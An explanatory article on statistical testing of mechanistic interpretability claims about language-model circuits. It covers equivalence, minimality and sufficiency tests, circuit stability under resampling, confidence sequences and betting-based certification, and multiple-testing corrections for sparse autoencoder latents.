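Unlike an ordinary correlation, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) can detect relationships that are not straight lines. To get a p-value, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the full model's scores among the prompts, which breaks any link with the remaining network's scores, and recalculates HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the real data.

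The minimality test compares each edge in a circuit with edges presumed unnecessary. We don't know which edges are unnecessary, so Shi and colleagues create some by adding a random path to the circuit and assuming it is useless. They then remove one of the path's new edges and record how much the score changes. They did this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 Small circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others. They apply a Bonferroni correction because testing every edge in a circuit requires many tests.

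The sufficiency and partial necessity tests each use 100 random circuits, built from random paths from input to output. Each random circuit either beats the candidate or does not, so the number that beat it follows a binomial distribution, as in the example of the 29 random circuits.

### Results for six circuits

Two of the six circuits are synthetic. A program called Tracr translates short pieces of code into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One of these models reverses a sequence and the other calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

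Researchers had found the other four circuits in trained models. In indirect object identification, or IOI, GPT-2 Small is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next word before converting it into a probability. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the IOI circuit by hand. The Greater-Than circuit, also in GPT-2 Small, is for completing years. The Induction circuit is in a two-layer model that should complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The Docstring circuit is in a four-layer model that predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

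| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which it outscores the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Always tied |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | 10% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

In these three strict tests, a circuit passes if the test does not reject the null. (The caption on the published table of results has this the wrong way round, but the text and the p-values are clear.)

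The Tracr circuits provide less evidence about the equivalence test than the table suggests. By design, they give exactly the same output as the full model, so every comparison is a tie and Shi and colleagues could not run the test. For the trained models, the test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model but ignores by how much. A circuit would therefore fail if it always scored slightly below the full model, but pass if it scored slightly above it half the time and far below it the other half.

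The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed the minimality test by a wide margin. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit one after another, starting with the least important. They could remove about 50% of the Greater-Than edges without changing that circuit's faithfulness, and about 20% of the IOI edges with little loss. These failures mean that the published diagrams include edges that do not help to explain the behaviour, not that the circuits leave out something important.

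It is doubtful that the Docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The paper's main results list it as minimal, but an appendix lists only Induction and Tracr as passing and reports that fewer than half of the Docstring edges differ significantly from the random ones. The discrepancy may arise because the data are inconclusive about whether some edges are needed.

A circuit can be larger than necessary even if every edge in it is needed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes local minimality, where removing any single component breaks the circuit, from subset minimality, where removing any combination breaks it. The strictest version, cardinal minimality, requires that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the model. Testing one edge at a time can also miss edges that matter. If two edges carry the same information, removing only one has no effect, so the test may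 classify both as unnecessary even though the circuit needs one of them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found an extreme case, a large docstring circuit in which no single edge had an effect above the paper's threshold.

Checking every combination of edges is possible only for small circuits. Eight edges have 256 subsets, but 50 edges have over a quadrillion. *Circuit Condensation* avoids this problem by training the model further until the behaviour depends on few enough edges to check, sometimes only three, so the result describes the retrained model. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) instead limited the size of the circuits. In each of five language models with 144 attention heads, it tested all 10,296 pairs of heads and found only one pair that was sufficient for the task.

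### Passing for lack of evidence

A circuit passes the strict tests when the null hypothesis is not rejected, so collecting less data makes passing easier. With only six prompts, every circuit passes the equivalence test at the 0.05 level, because the p-value is 0.051 even if the full model outperforms the circuit on all six.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, warns biologists against the same mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. The standard remedy is an equivalence test in the usual statistical sense, which reverses the hypotheses. As *Replication of null results* explains, the researcher tries to reject the null hypothesis that the true effect lies outside the range of effects small enough to ignore. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. One must reject the claim that the effect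 is below the range, and the other the claim that it is above.

For a circuit, we would have to reject two hypotheses, that it outscores the model on at most 40% of prompts and that it outscores the model on at least 60%. The table compares the two approaches at the 0.05 significance level. The unequal circuit outscores the model on 24% of all possible prompts, the rate observed for IOI, and the equal circuit outscores it on 50%.

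| Prompts | Shi and colleagues' test: chance that the unequal circuit passes | Reversed test: chance that the equal circuit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% |
| 100 | 4% | 24% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 77% |

With little data, the first test passes a bad circuit and the reversed test fails a good one. The reversed test is better for claiming equivalence, because its false-positive rate is the probability of wrongly making that claim. Some circuit researchers already use it. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, reports two one-sided tests for its comparisons.

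A circuit passes Shi and colleagues' tests when the null is not rejected, so the passes they report are weaker evidence than the failures, each of which is a rejected null. The Induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, on a dataset of 40 text sequences. Its HSIC rounds to 0.001, the same as for IOI and Docstring, which both failed with p-values of 0.01. HSIC values from different tasks are not strictly comparable, but Induction may have passed because the test had too little power. Shi and colleagues say they did not study the type II error of the equivalence and independence tests, so we cannot tell.

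More data would create a different problem for the independence test. Its null hypothesis is that there is no dependence at all, and Greater-Than failed even though its HSIC rounds to 0.000. With a large enough sample, the test would probably reject the null for almost any circuit in a real language model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve because many behaviours depend on distributed representations and redundant pathways. It would be more useful to choose the largest dependence we are willing to ignore and test whether the true value is smaller.

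In the minimality test, the Bonferroni correction also makes passing easier. With 100 edges, the test declares an edge unnecessary only if its p-value is at most 0.0005. This protects against wrongly discarding a useful edge, but a circuit passes if the test finds no unnecessary edges, so the test is more lenient on larger circuits. To show that every edge is needed, we would test each one against the null that it matters no more than the random edges usually do, and require that the null be rejected for every edge. This would need no correction, because we would make a false claim only if an unneeded edge passed its own 5% test.

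### Power against random circuits

In the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, a circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected, so a pass is positive evidence. If a circuit's true win rate is 90%, the highest the null allows, it has a 5.8% chance of beating at least 95 of 100 random circuits, which is slightly too high for the 0.05 level. Its chance of beating at least 96 is 2.4%. A circuit must therefore win at least 96 comparisons to pass, and the false-positive rate is at most 2.4%.

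The test's power depends on how far the true win rate is above 90%:

| True win rate | Power with 100 random circuits |
|---|---|
| 95% | 44% |
| 97% | 82% |
| 99% | over 99% |

With a sample of 100 random circuits, a circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits will fail the test more often than it passes. Sampling 200 raises the power in this case to about 80%. Shi and colleagues' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor, so there is little reason to use only 100.

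However, a high win rate may not be informative if the random circuits are easy to beat. A random circuit as small as the candidate will usually lack some connection that the task requires. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits was more faithful than all 100 random edge sets of the same size. For any one circuit, 100 wins out of 100 is strong evidence of a win rate above 97%. But because all 75 circuits had the same perfect record, we cannot use this comparison to determine which of them are better.

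Shi and colleagues make the comparison harder by using larger random circuits. The Docstring and Induction circuits still beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits with 90%. The 90% result is less surprising than it sounds, because a random circuit that large can still miss something essential. If each edge were included independently with probability 0.9, the chance of including all of 50 particular edges would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Shi and colleagues draw whole paths, so their probabilities differ.

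If a small circuit really produces the behaviour, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only when it contains the small circuit. To test this, they plotted how often random circuits of different sizes matched the small circuit's faithfulness and how often they contained it. The two curves were roughly similar, more closely for Induction than for Docstring.

The candidate also came from a search, unlike the random circuits. If someone drew 1,000 random circuits and kept the most faithful, that circuit would beat about 99.9% of new random circuits on the same prompts and almost certainly pass the sufficiency test. It would be true that the circuit beats 90% of random circuits, even though nobody had discovered a mechanism.

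In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched for attention heads that make Pythia-410M's answer depend on how many times each of two symbols appears in the prompt. Their null hypothesis accounts for the search itself. To see what the search would find without a real effect, they randomly swapped the high-count and low-count labels within pairs of prompts and repeated the whole search 99 times. In a separate experiment, they chose eight heads using only symbolic prompts, then removed them while the model judged which of two states had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers. Because the heads were chosen on a different task, the search could not have fitted the peculiarities of the test prompts.

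### When removing more does less damage

All four circuits from trained models passed the partial necessity test when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from outside the candidate. When they drew them from the whole model, the Docstring circuit failed. Its edges therefore matter more than the edges left out, but not clearly more than a random set of the same size drawn from all edges.

Tests with larger random circuits also showed, surprisingly, that for IOI and Greater-Than, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the candidate circuit. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt containing different names or years, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

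For example, suppose the model's IOI score is 3, meaning that it rates "Mary" as much more likely than "John". Replacing every activation with its value on a sentence about three other people is the same as running the model on that sentence. Neither name appears there, so the score is about 0. If we replace only the circuit's activations, the model combines activations from two different sentences, which might push the score to −1. Shi and colleagues measure damage by the squared distance from the original score, which is 9 for replacing everything and 16 for replacing only the circuit.

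They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit. Heavy damage can mean that the circuit was important or that the mixture disrupted the rest of the model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares its circuit with random edges at equal size, which at least gives the random edges a similar chance to cause disruption. The study also removed its circuit and reran the discovery method on what remained, but found no strong backup circuit.

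### The choice of replacement values

The replacement values affect the other tests too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies of circuits and components and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in what they replaced (whole components, single edges or longer paths), what they put in its place, and whether they replaced it at every position in the text.

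Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each component outside the IOI circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's score. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name, and a score above 100% means it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The variant that best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described replaces single edges at the specified positions, and its median score was well over 100%.

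A circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On the real prompts, a few percentages were in the tens of thousands. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts, so its score needs at least a confidence interval.

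Miller and colleagues show that even a model whose circuit we know cannot settle which procedure is right. In the Tracr model that calculates the proportion of x's, one edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, so the edge appears unnecessary. Replacing it with zero destroys the position information, and the model fails. Whether the "correct" circuit includes the edge therefore depends on which replacement we use.

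Redwood Research argues for replacing a component's output with its values on other inputs, rather than with zero or an average, which the component may never produce. If a component outputs −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the rest, its average is 0, and later parts of the network may respond unpredictably to that value. Values from other inputs are normal for the component but have no connection with the current input. Miller and colleagues do not think that one method is always best. In IOI, zeros also remove the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Averages over similar sentences preserve that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. The researcher should say which of these two tasks the circuit is meant to explain.

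More recent studies confirm that the choice of replacement value can reverse the verdict on a circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept only the attention heads in its proposed circuit and replaced the output of the rest. With one kind of replacement value, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. With an average over closely matched prompts, the circuit did better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to check whether the more faithful one also performed better on new prompts. In one group of circuits, the more faithful one performed worse in 24.4% of comparisons when replacement values came from other inputs, and in 46.2%, close to chance, when they were averages.

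The error rates of the random-circuit tests therefore apply only to one combination of circuit, prompts and replacement method. A false-positive rate of 2.4% measured with replacement values from a similar prompt may not hold for the same circuit when the replacement values are zeros. Li and colleagues keep their selected heads fixed and repeat the measurements with eight combinations of removal and replacement, which shows how much the result depends on the method.

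### Testing what the parts compute

A circuit could pass all five tests while the researchers misunderstand how it works. Wang and colleagues, for example, proposed that certain heads in the IOI circuit find the repeated name and stop later heads from selecting it. Shi and colleagues' tests would give the same results if this account were wrong, and other circuits might pass them too. Causal scrubbing tests such accounts, because a wrong account usually permits replacements that harm the output.

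*Circuit Condensation* runs a more targeted test of the account of IOI. It takes the information that these heads supposedly carry in one sentence and inserts it into another. If the account is right, the model should switch to the other name. It did so in 93% of pairs in the retrained model and 64.5% in the original model. A random set of the same number of edges produced the switch in 3% of pairs, and a deliberately false account produced it in none.

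The comparison with the false account shows that whether the intervention flips the answer depends on the account being tested. The gap between the two models is harder to interpret, because the account may be incomplete for the original model, or the original model may spread the same information over edges that the intervention did not change.

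## How many interventions does a mechanistic claim need, and when may the test stop?

Every faithfulness score is an average over a finite set of prompts, and most published circuits came from a search on one such set. Papers usually report one circuit and one score, so readers can't tell how much either would change with another set of prompts.

### How much circuits change from one sample to the next

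*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux and colleagues, posted October 2025, published at ICML 2026) measured this for GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model from Meta. The three tasks were choosing the right name (IOI), completing years, and making a verb agree with its subject. The search methods were variants of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much patching each edge would change the output. It averages these estimates over the prompts, then applies a rule to select a small set of edges.

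For GPT-2 Small, they also computed the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect, and with the gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. This variation would matter little for a single edge, because averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error one-tenth of the standard deviation. But the selection rule must keep or drop each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges, and slight shifts in the averages change which edges near the cut-off are kept.

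Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much whole circuits change when the prompts are resampled. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561, at which two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. It ranged from 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama model on years to 1.00 for GPT-2 Small on verb agreement, where every resample gave the same circuit. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task they bootstrapped, only GPT-2 Small on verb agreement meets that standard.

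Circuits varied less across newly generated datasets, with an index of 0.79, than across bootstrap resamples of the old one. This is odd, because new draws from the same source should vary about as much as bootstrap resamples. For Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's also fell from 66% to 15%. The two procedures may therefore have differed in more than the sampling, such as in the size or content of the datasets.

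The search settings mattered at least as much as the prompts. On the year task, two settings for the instruction-tuned Llama model produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three. Their predictions differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so there is no reason to prefer either circuit based on error rate. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on GPT-2 Small, they obtained 330 circuits for the same task. In total, 464 of the model's edges appeared in at least one circuit, but fewer than ten appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

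Circuits are not arbitrary, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also varied the analyst's choices, on one model and one task, and found that discovered circuits had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each edge appears across many settings and uses the counts to sort the edges into core, contingent and noise. The counts apply only to the settings the researcher chose. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit's structure stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

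All this work concerns the search for a circuit. Measuring how well an existing circuit performs is a simpler problem, because only its score is uncertain.

### Writing the score as an average

Asiaee presented a method for this problem, Certified Interventional Fidelity, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. It begins by stating the estimand, the exact quantity that the experiment should measure:

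θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from 𝒟 and I drawn from Π

Here X is an input, I is an intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. The researcher has to specify the input distribution 𝒟 and the intervention distribution Π. Many common scores fit this form.

One is interchange intervention accuracy, which measures whether a simpler model responds to internal changes as the original does. Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits has 512 units in one layer, and someone proposes a smaller network that keeps 256 of them. A single run of the test has four steps:

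1. Draw a source image and a donor image at random.
2. Select each of the 256 shared units with probability p.
3. Run both networks on the source image, but give each selected unit the value it has on the donor image.
4. Record whether the two networks predict the same digit.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the probability that the smaller network's prediction matches the original network's. If p = 0, nothing is swapped, and the test only compares predictions on ordinary images. With a larger p, the smaller network must also match the original when its internal state mixes two images.

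The other estimand is the average patching recovery, the share of the original score that returns when the researcher restores the chosen heads' activations. Asiaee clips this share to between 0 and 1 for each prompt. If the set of heads is fixed, only the choice of prompts is random.

With the score in this form, the null hypothesis can be that its average is below 0.90. Asiaee calls rejecting such a null "certifying" the claim. The false-positive rate is the probability of certifying a circuit or smaller network whose average score is below 0.90.

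### Planning a fixed number of runs

Suppose the researcher decides on the number of runs n in advance and wants a confidence interval that extends ε on either side of the observed average. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, shows that the interval has a confidence level of at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where log is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence, log(2/0.05) is 3.689. A half-width of 0.05 therefore takes 3.689/0.005, or 738 runs.

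| Half-width | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 6,623 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many runs, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only 44% more. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the model, though size determines how long each run takes.

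The runs must be independent draws, but data from language models often are not. A researcher who records activations at 200 positions in each of 50 texts has 10,000 measurements, but measurements from the same text tend to resemble each other. If their correlation within a text is 0.5, the average is only as precise as one from about 100 independent measurements. Treating all 10,000 as independent would make the interval ten times too narrow. A simple remedy is to average within each text and use the number of texts as the sample size.

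Because runs on a small model take little compute, researchers seldom have to settle for a borderline result. If a test has 80% power at the 0.05 level, about 74% of its significant results will have p-values below 0.01, and 39% will be below 0.001. A p-value of 0.03 therefore suggests that the study may have been too small. If the researcher responds by adding runs to the same sample and testing again, the 5% error rate no longer holds. To keep that rate, the researcher can collect a new sample of a size fixed in advance and test it on its own.

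### Why stopping at a good result breaks the guarantee

An average fluctuates as data come in. Each time the researcher checks it, there is another chance to catch it at a misleading value, and someone who stops at the first significant result keeps that value. Medical statisticians worked out the consequences for clinical trials decades ago. The table combines figures from Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, and from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. It gives the false-positive rate for someone who tests at the 0.05 level at each of several equally spaced looks:

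| Number of looks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The last row means that someone who can keep adding data and testing indefinitely will eventually reject any true null. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) raises the same problem for website experiments, where people can watch results continuously. The error rate rises fastest in small samples. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* (Szucs, 2016) simulates researchers who start with six observations and test again after each new one. Their false-positive rate passes 10% at ten observations and 15% at sixteen.

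A confidence sequence lets the researcher check the results as often as they like and stop at any point, for any reason, without making the intervals invalid. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. There is a 95% probability that every interval in a 95% confidence sequence contains the true value, whereas the 95% for an ordinary interval applies only to one sample size chosen in advance.

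Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n runs has an error probability of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

For δ = 0.05, δₙ is 0.030 after one run, 0.0076 after two and 0.0034 after three. Each interval is the Hoeffding interval with δₙ in place of δ. The δₙ values for all n sum to 0.05, so the probability that any interval is wrong is at most 0.05.

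Allowing a check after every run requires a wider interval. After 2,000 runs, the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance. Reaching a half-width of 0.05 takes 4,172 runs instead of 738. Someone who needs only a few checks can get a narrower interval by scheduling them in advance. With four planned checks and an error probability of 0.0125 for each, the half-width at 2,000 runs is 0.036.

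### Betting against a candidate value

The Hoeffding intervals are wide partly because they use only the fact that the scores lie between 0 and 1. If two networks agree on 99% of runs, the scores hardly vary, so it should take fewer runs to estimate their average. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops confidence sequences that are narrower when the scores vary less.

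Suppose we want to rule out that the two networks agree on exactly 90% of runs. We start with a capital of 1 and bet against this candidate value, m = 0.90. Before each run we choose a stake λ, using only the results of earlier runs. We then observe the score B, which is 1 if the networks agree and 0 if they don't, and multiply our capital by 1 + λ(B − m). After n runs the capital is

Kₙ(m) = [1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)] × … × [1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m)]

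With a stake of 0.5, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the true rate is 0.90, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and no other choice of stakes gives an expected profit either. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of the capital ever reaching 1/δ in a fair game like this is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, we can therefore reject the value 0.90 if our capital reaches 20, however many times we have checked the results.

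At this stake it takes 62 agreements in a row, because 1.05^62 is 20.6. A single disagreement cancels the gains from about 12 agreements.

To get a confidence interval, we play this game against every candidate value between 0 and 1, using the same runs. The interval contains the values against which our capital is still below 20. We can certify an accuracy of at least 0.90 once the whole interval lies at or above 0.90.

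The best stake depends on the true rate, which we don't know. If the networks agree on 92% of runs, a constant stake of 0.5 shrinks the capital in the long run, even though the tested value of 0.90 is wrong. The best constant stake is about 0.22, and the capital then takes roughly 1,260 runs to reach 20. Asiaee's method starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after every run using the Online Newton Step, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A poor stake delays the result but can't raise the false-positive rate, as long as we choose it before seeing the next score.

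Asiaee checked the guarantee by simulation, with 500 repetitions for each setting. In the most demanding setting, the experimenter checks the interval after every 10 runs and stops as soon as it excludes a chosen value. The main text reports that the betting intervals contained the true value in as few as 93.0% of repetitions. The appendix shows that this figure is for 90% intervals; it would be too low for 95% intervals. Under the same stopping rule, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of repetitions, and the 99% intervals in 99.2%. The Hoeffding intervals contained it in every repetition, which confirms that they are wider than necessary.

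Teneggi and Sulam (2024) had already used betting, in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, to test whether a concept such as "stripes" matters to an image classifier. In their simplest test, the null hypothesis is that the classifier's output is independent of how strongly the concept is present in an image. Each round takes two images and swaps their concept scores. If the null is true, the swapped pairs look just like the real ones and the bettor cannot expect to profit. The test rejects the null when the bettor's capital reaches 1/δ, and concepts with earlier rejections rank as more important. The ranking has no error guarantee, because Teneggi and Sulam leave the theory of rejection times for future work. The test also involves no intervention on the classifier, so "stick" may seem important to the class "dog" only because sticks tend to appear with dogs. A second version accounts for the other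 concepts.

### Looking for failures on purpose

A researcher who has seen a circuit fail on certain interventions may want to try more like them. A plain average of the results would then overstate how often the circuit fails. Importance weighting corrects this by giving less weight to interventions sampled more often than they would be drawn under Π.

Suppose only one intervention in a hundred makes a smaller network disagree with the original, so the true disagreement rate is 0.01. A researcher finds that intervention and chooses it deliberately in 30% of runs, drawing from Π in the other 70%. It now comes up with probability 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3, or 0.307, so a plain average would put the disagreement rate at about 31%. Weighting each run by its intervention's probability under Π divided by its actual probability corrects this. The bad intervention gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033,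 and the expected weighted average is 0.307 × 0.033, which equals the true rate of 0.01 after rounding.

Continuing to draw some runs from Π keeps the weights bounded. If Π's share is 70%, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The researcher may change the deliberate part after every run, as long as they do so before seeing the next result.

Asiaee compared this with plain sampling from Π on the digit networks. One adaptive method favoured units with large outgoing weights, and the other favoured units that had been involved in past disagreements. The table gives the median number of runs over five random seeds:

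| Claim to establish | Plain sampling | Favouring large weights | Favouring past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement is below 0.70 (true value about 0.55) | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Agreement is at least 0.90 (true value about 0.92) | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Plain sampling had the lowest median for both claims, although favouring past failures was faster on three of the five seeds for the first claim. Asiaee nevertheless concludes that adaptive sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying good explanations. The networks disagreed on 45% of runs, so plain sampling could easily find failures. Adaptive sampling should help more when failures are rare, as in the one-in-a-hundred example.

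### Certification depends on how much is swapped

For the main digit experiment, Asiaee trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made smaller versions of it in several ways. These are the results for versions that keep 256 of the 512 units:

| How the smaller network was made | Agreement, p = 0.1 | Runs to certify 0.90: betting | Runs to certify 0.90: Hoeffding | Agreement, p = 0.5 |
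|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 | 0.689 |
| Replace removed units with combinations of kept ones | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 | 0.521 |

The betting method needed 13 to 18 times fewer runs. It needs at least 64 runs to certify 0.90, because the stake starts at zero and never exceeds 0.5. Even comparing the full network with itself takes 64 runs.

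At p = 0.1, a network that keeps units at random also passes, so certification at this level doesn't show that anyone has identified the important units. Any half of the units may be enough for this task.

When p rises to 0.5, no network is still certified at 0.90, and the data contradict the claim. After 5,000 runs the Hoeffding half-width is 0.046, so even the best of these networks has an agreement of at most about 0.735.

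Part of the drop may come from how the swap works. When p = 0.5, the swap replaces about half the units of a pruned network with values from the donor image. It replaces only about a quarter of the units in the original network, because the 256 units that the pruned network lacks keep their values from the source image. The donor image therefore has more influence on the pruned network, and the two networks may disagree for that reason alone. At p = 0.1 the proportions are 10% and 5%, so the source image still dominates both networks and the difference matters less.

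The right value of p depends on the claim. Testing whether a smaller network can stand in for the original under small internal changes requires a low p, while testing whether the two networks' parts correspond one by one requires a high p. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several values. The choice of score also matters more when disturbances are large. For one network at p = 0.5, agreement was 0.674 when the score counted matching predictions, but 0.578 when it measured the distance between the predicted probabilities. The confidence intervals for the two scores overlapped at p = 0.2 and below, but not at p = 0.5.

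Two explanations can be compared more efficiently by testing both on the same images and swaps and analysing the difference between their scores. At p = 0.5, Asiaee estimated a difference of 0.033 between the second and third networks in the table. With a half-width of 0.067, the Hoeffding interval includes zero and so doesn't establish which network is better, while the betting interval, with a half-width of 0.016, excludes zero. This applies to two networks chosen in advance, because picking the best of many candidates requires a further correction.

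### Thirteen heads or three

The second experiment measured patching recovery for IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small. Asiaee tested five sets of attention heads, each with up to 2,000 runs:

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90: betting | Runs to certify 0.90: Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.95: betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | Not within 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | Not within 2,000 | 1,545 |
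| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

With Hoeffding intervals, the 13-head circuit passes the 0.90 threshold and the 3-head circuit fails, but this is weak evidence for the larger circuit because their recoveries differ by only 0.008. The 3-head circuit fails because the half-width after 2,000 runs is 0.070, which puts its lower limit at 0.894. With betting intervals, whose half-width is about 0.005, all five circuits pass at both 0.90 and 0.95, and the 3-head circuit needs only eight more runs than the 13-head circuit to reach 0.90.

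The other ten heads may still matter. The three are "name movers", which copy the chosen name to the output. When we restore their activations from the original prompt, we supply an answer that earlier heads may already have worked out. The model then produces the right name whether or not those earlier heads are working on the altered prompt. High recovery is good evidence that the name movers carry the answer, but we learn little from it about how the model finds that answer.

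Clipping also hides some differences between circuits. Suppose one circuit recovers 90% of the original score on every prompt, while another recovers 80% on half the prompts and 300% on the rest. After clipping, both average 90%, although the second is far less faithful. Miller and colleagues found IOI scores well above 100% under some procedures, so this could matter in practice.

More runs would narrow the intervals for three and 13 heads but wouldn't show what the other ten do. Finding that out takes a different intervention, such as removing the ten heads while letting the name movers compute their own activations. To show that the three name movers are unusual, a researcher would also have to restore random sets of three heads and compare their recovery with that of the name movers.

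## How are false discoveries limited when thousands of latents are tested?

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, and a researcher looking for the ones related to some topic may test them all. Suppose an autoencoder has 32,768 latents and none of them is related to whether a film review is favourable. If we test each one at the 0.05 level, we expect about 1,638 false discoveries (0.05 × 32,768).

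*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example in which 100 of about 10,000 latents have a real effect. Even if tests at the 5% level detect all 100, about 83% of the discoveries are false.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

With a Bonferroni correction for m tests, we reject a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. Each true null then has at most a 0.05/m chance of being rejected, and there are at most m true nulls, so the chance of any false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 0.05. This bound holds however the tests are related, because it comes from adding up the individual probabilities.

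For 32,768 latents, the p-value cut-off is about 0.0000015. Detecting a given effect with 80% power then takes about four times as many sentences as in a single test. If the p-values come from shuffling the labels, the researcher also needs at least 655,359 shuffles to reach a p-value this small.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead, which allows more discoveries. The table applies both corrections to ten invented p-values, with a 5% target for each:

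| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.640 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

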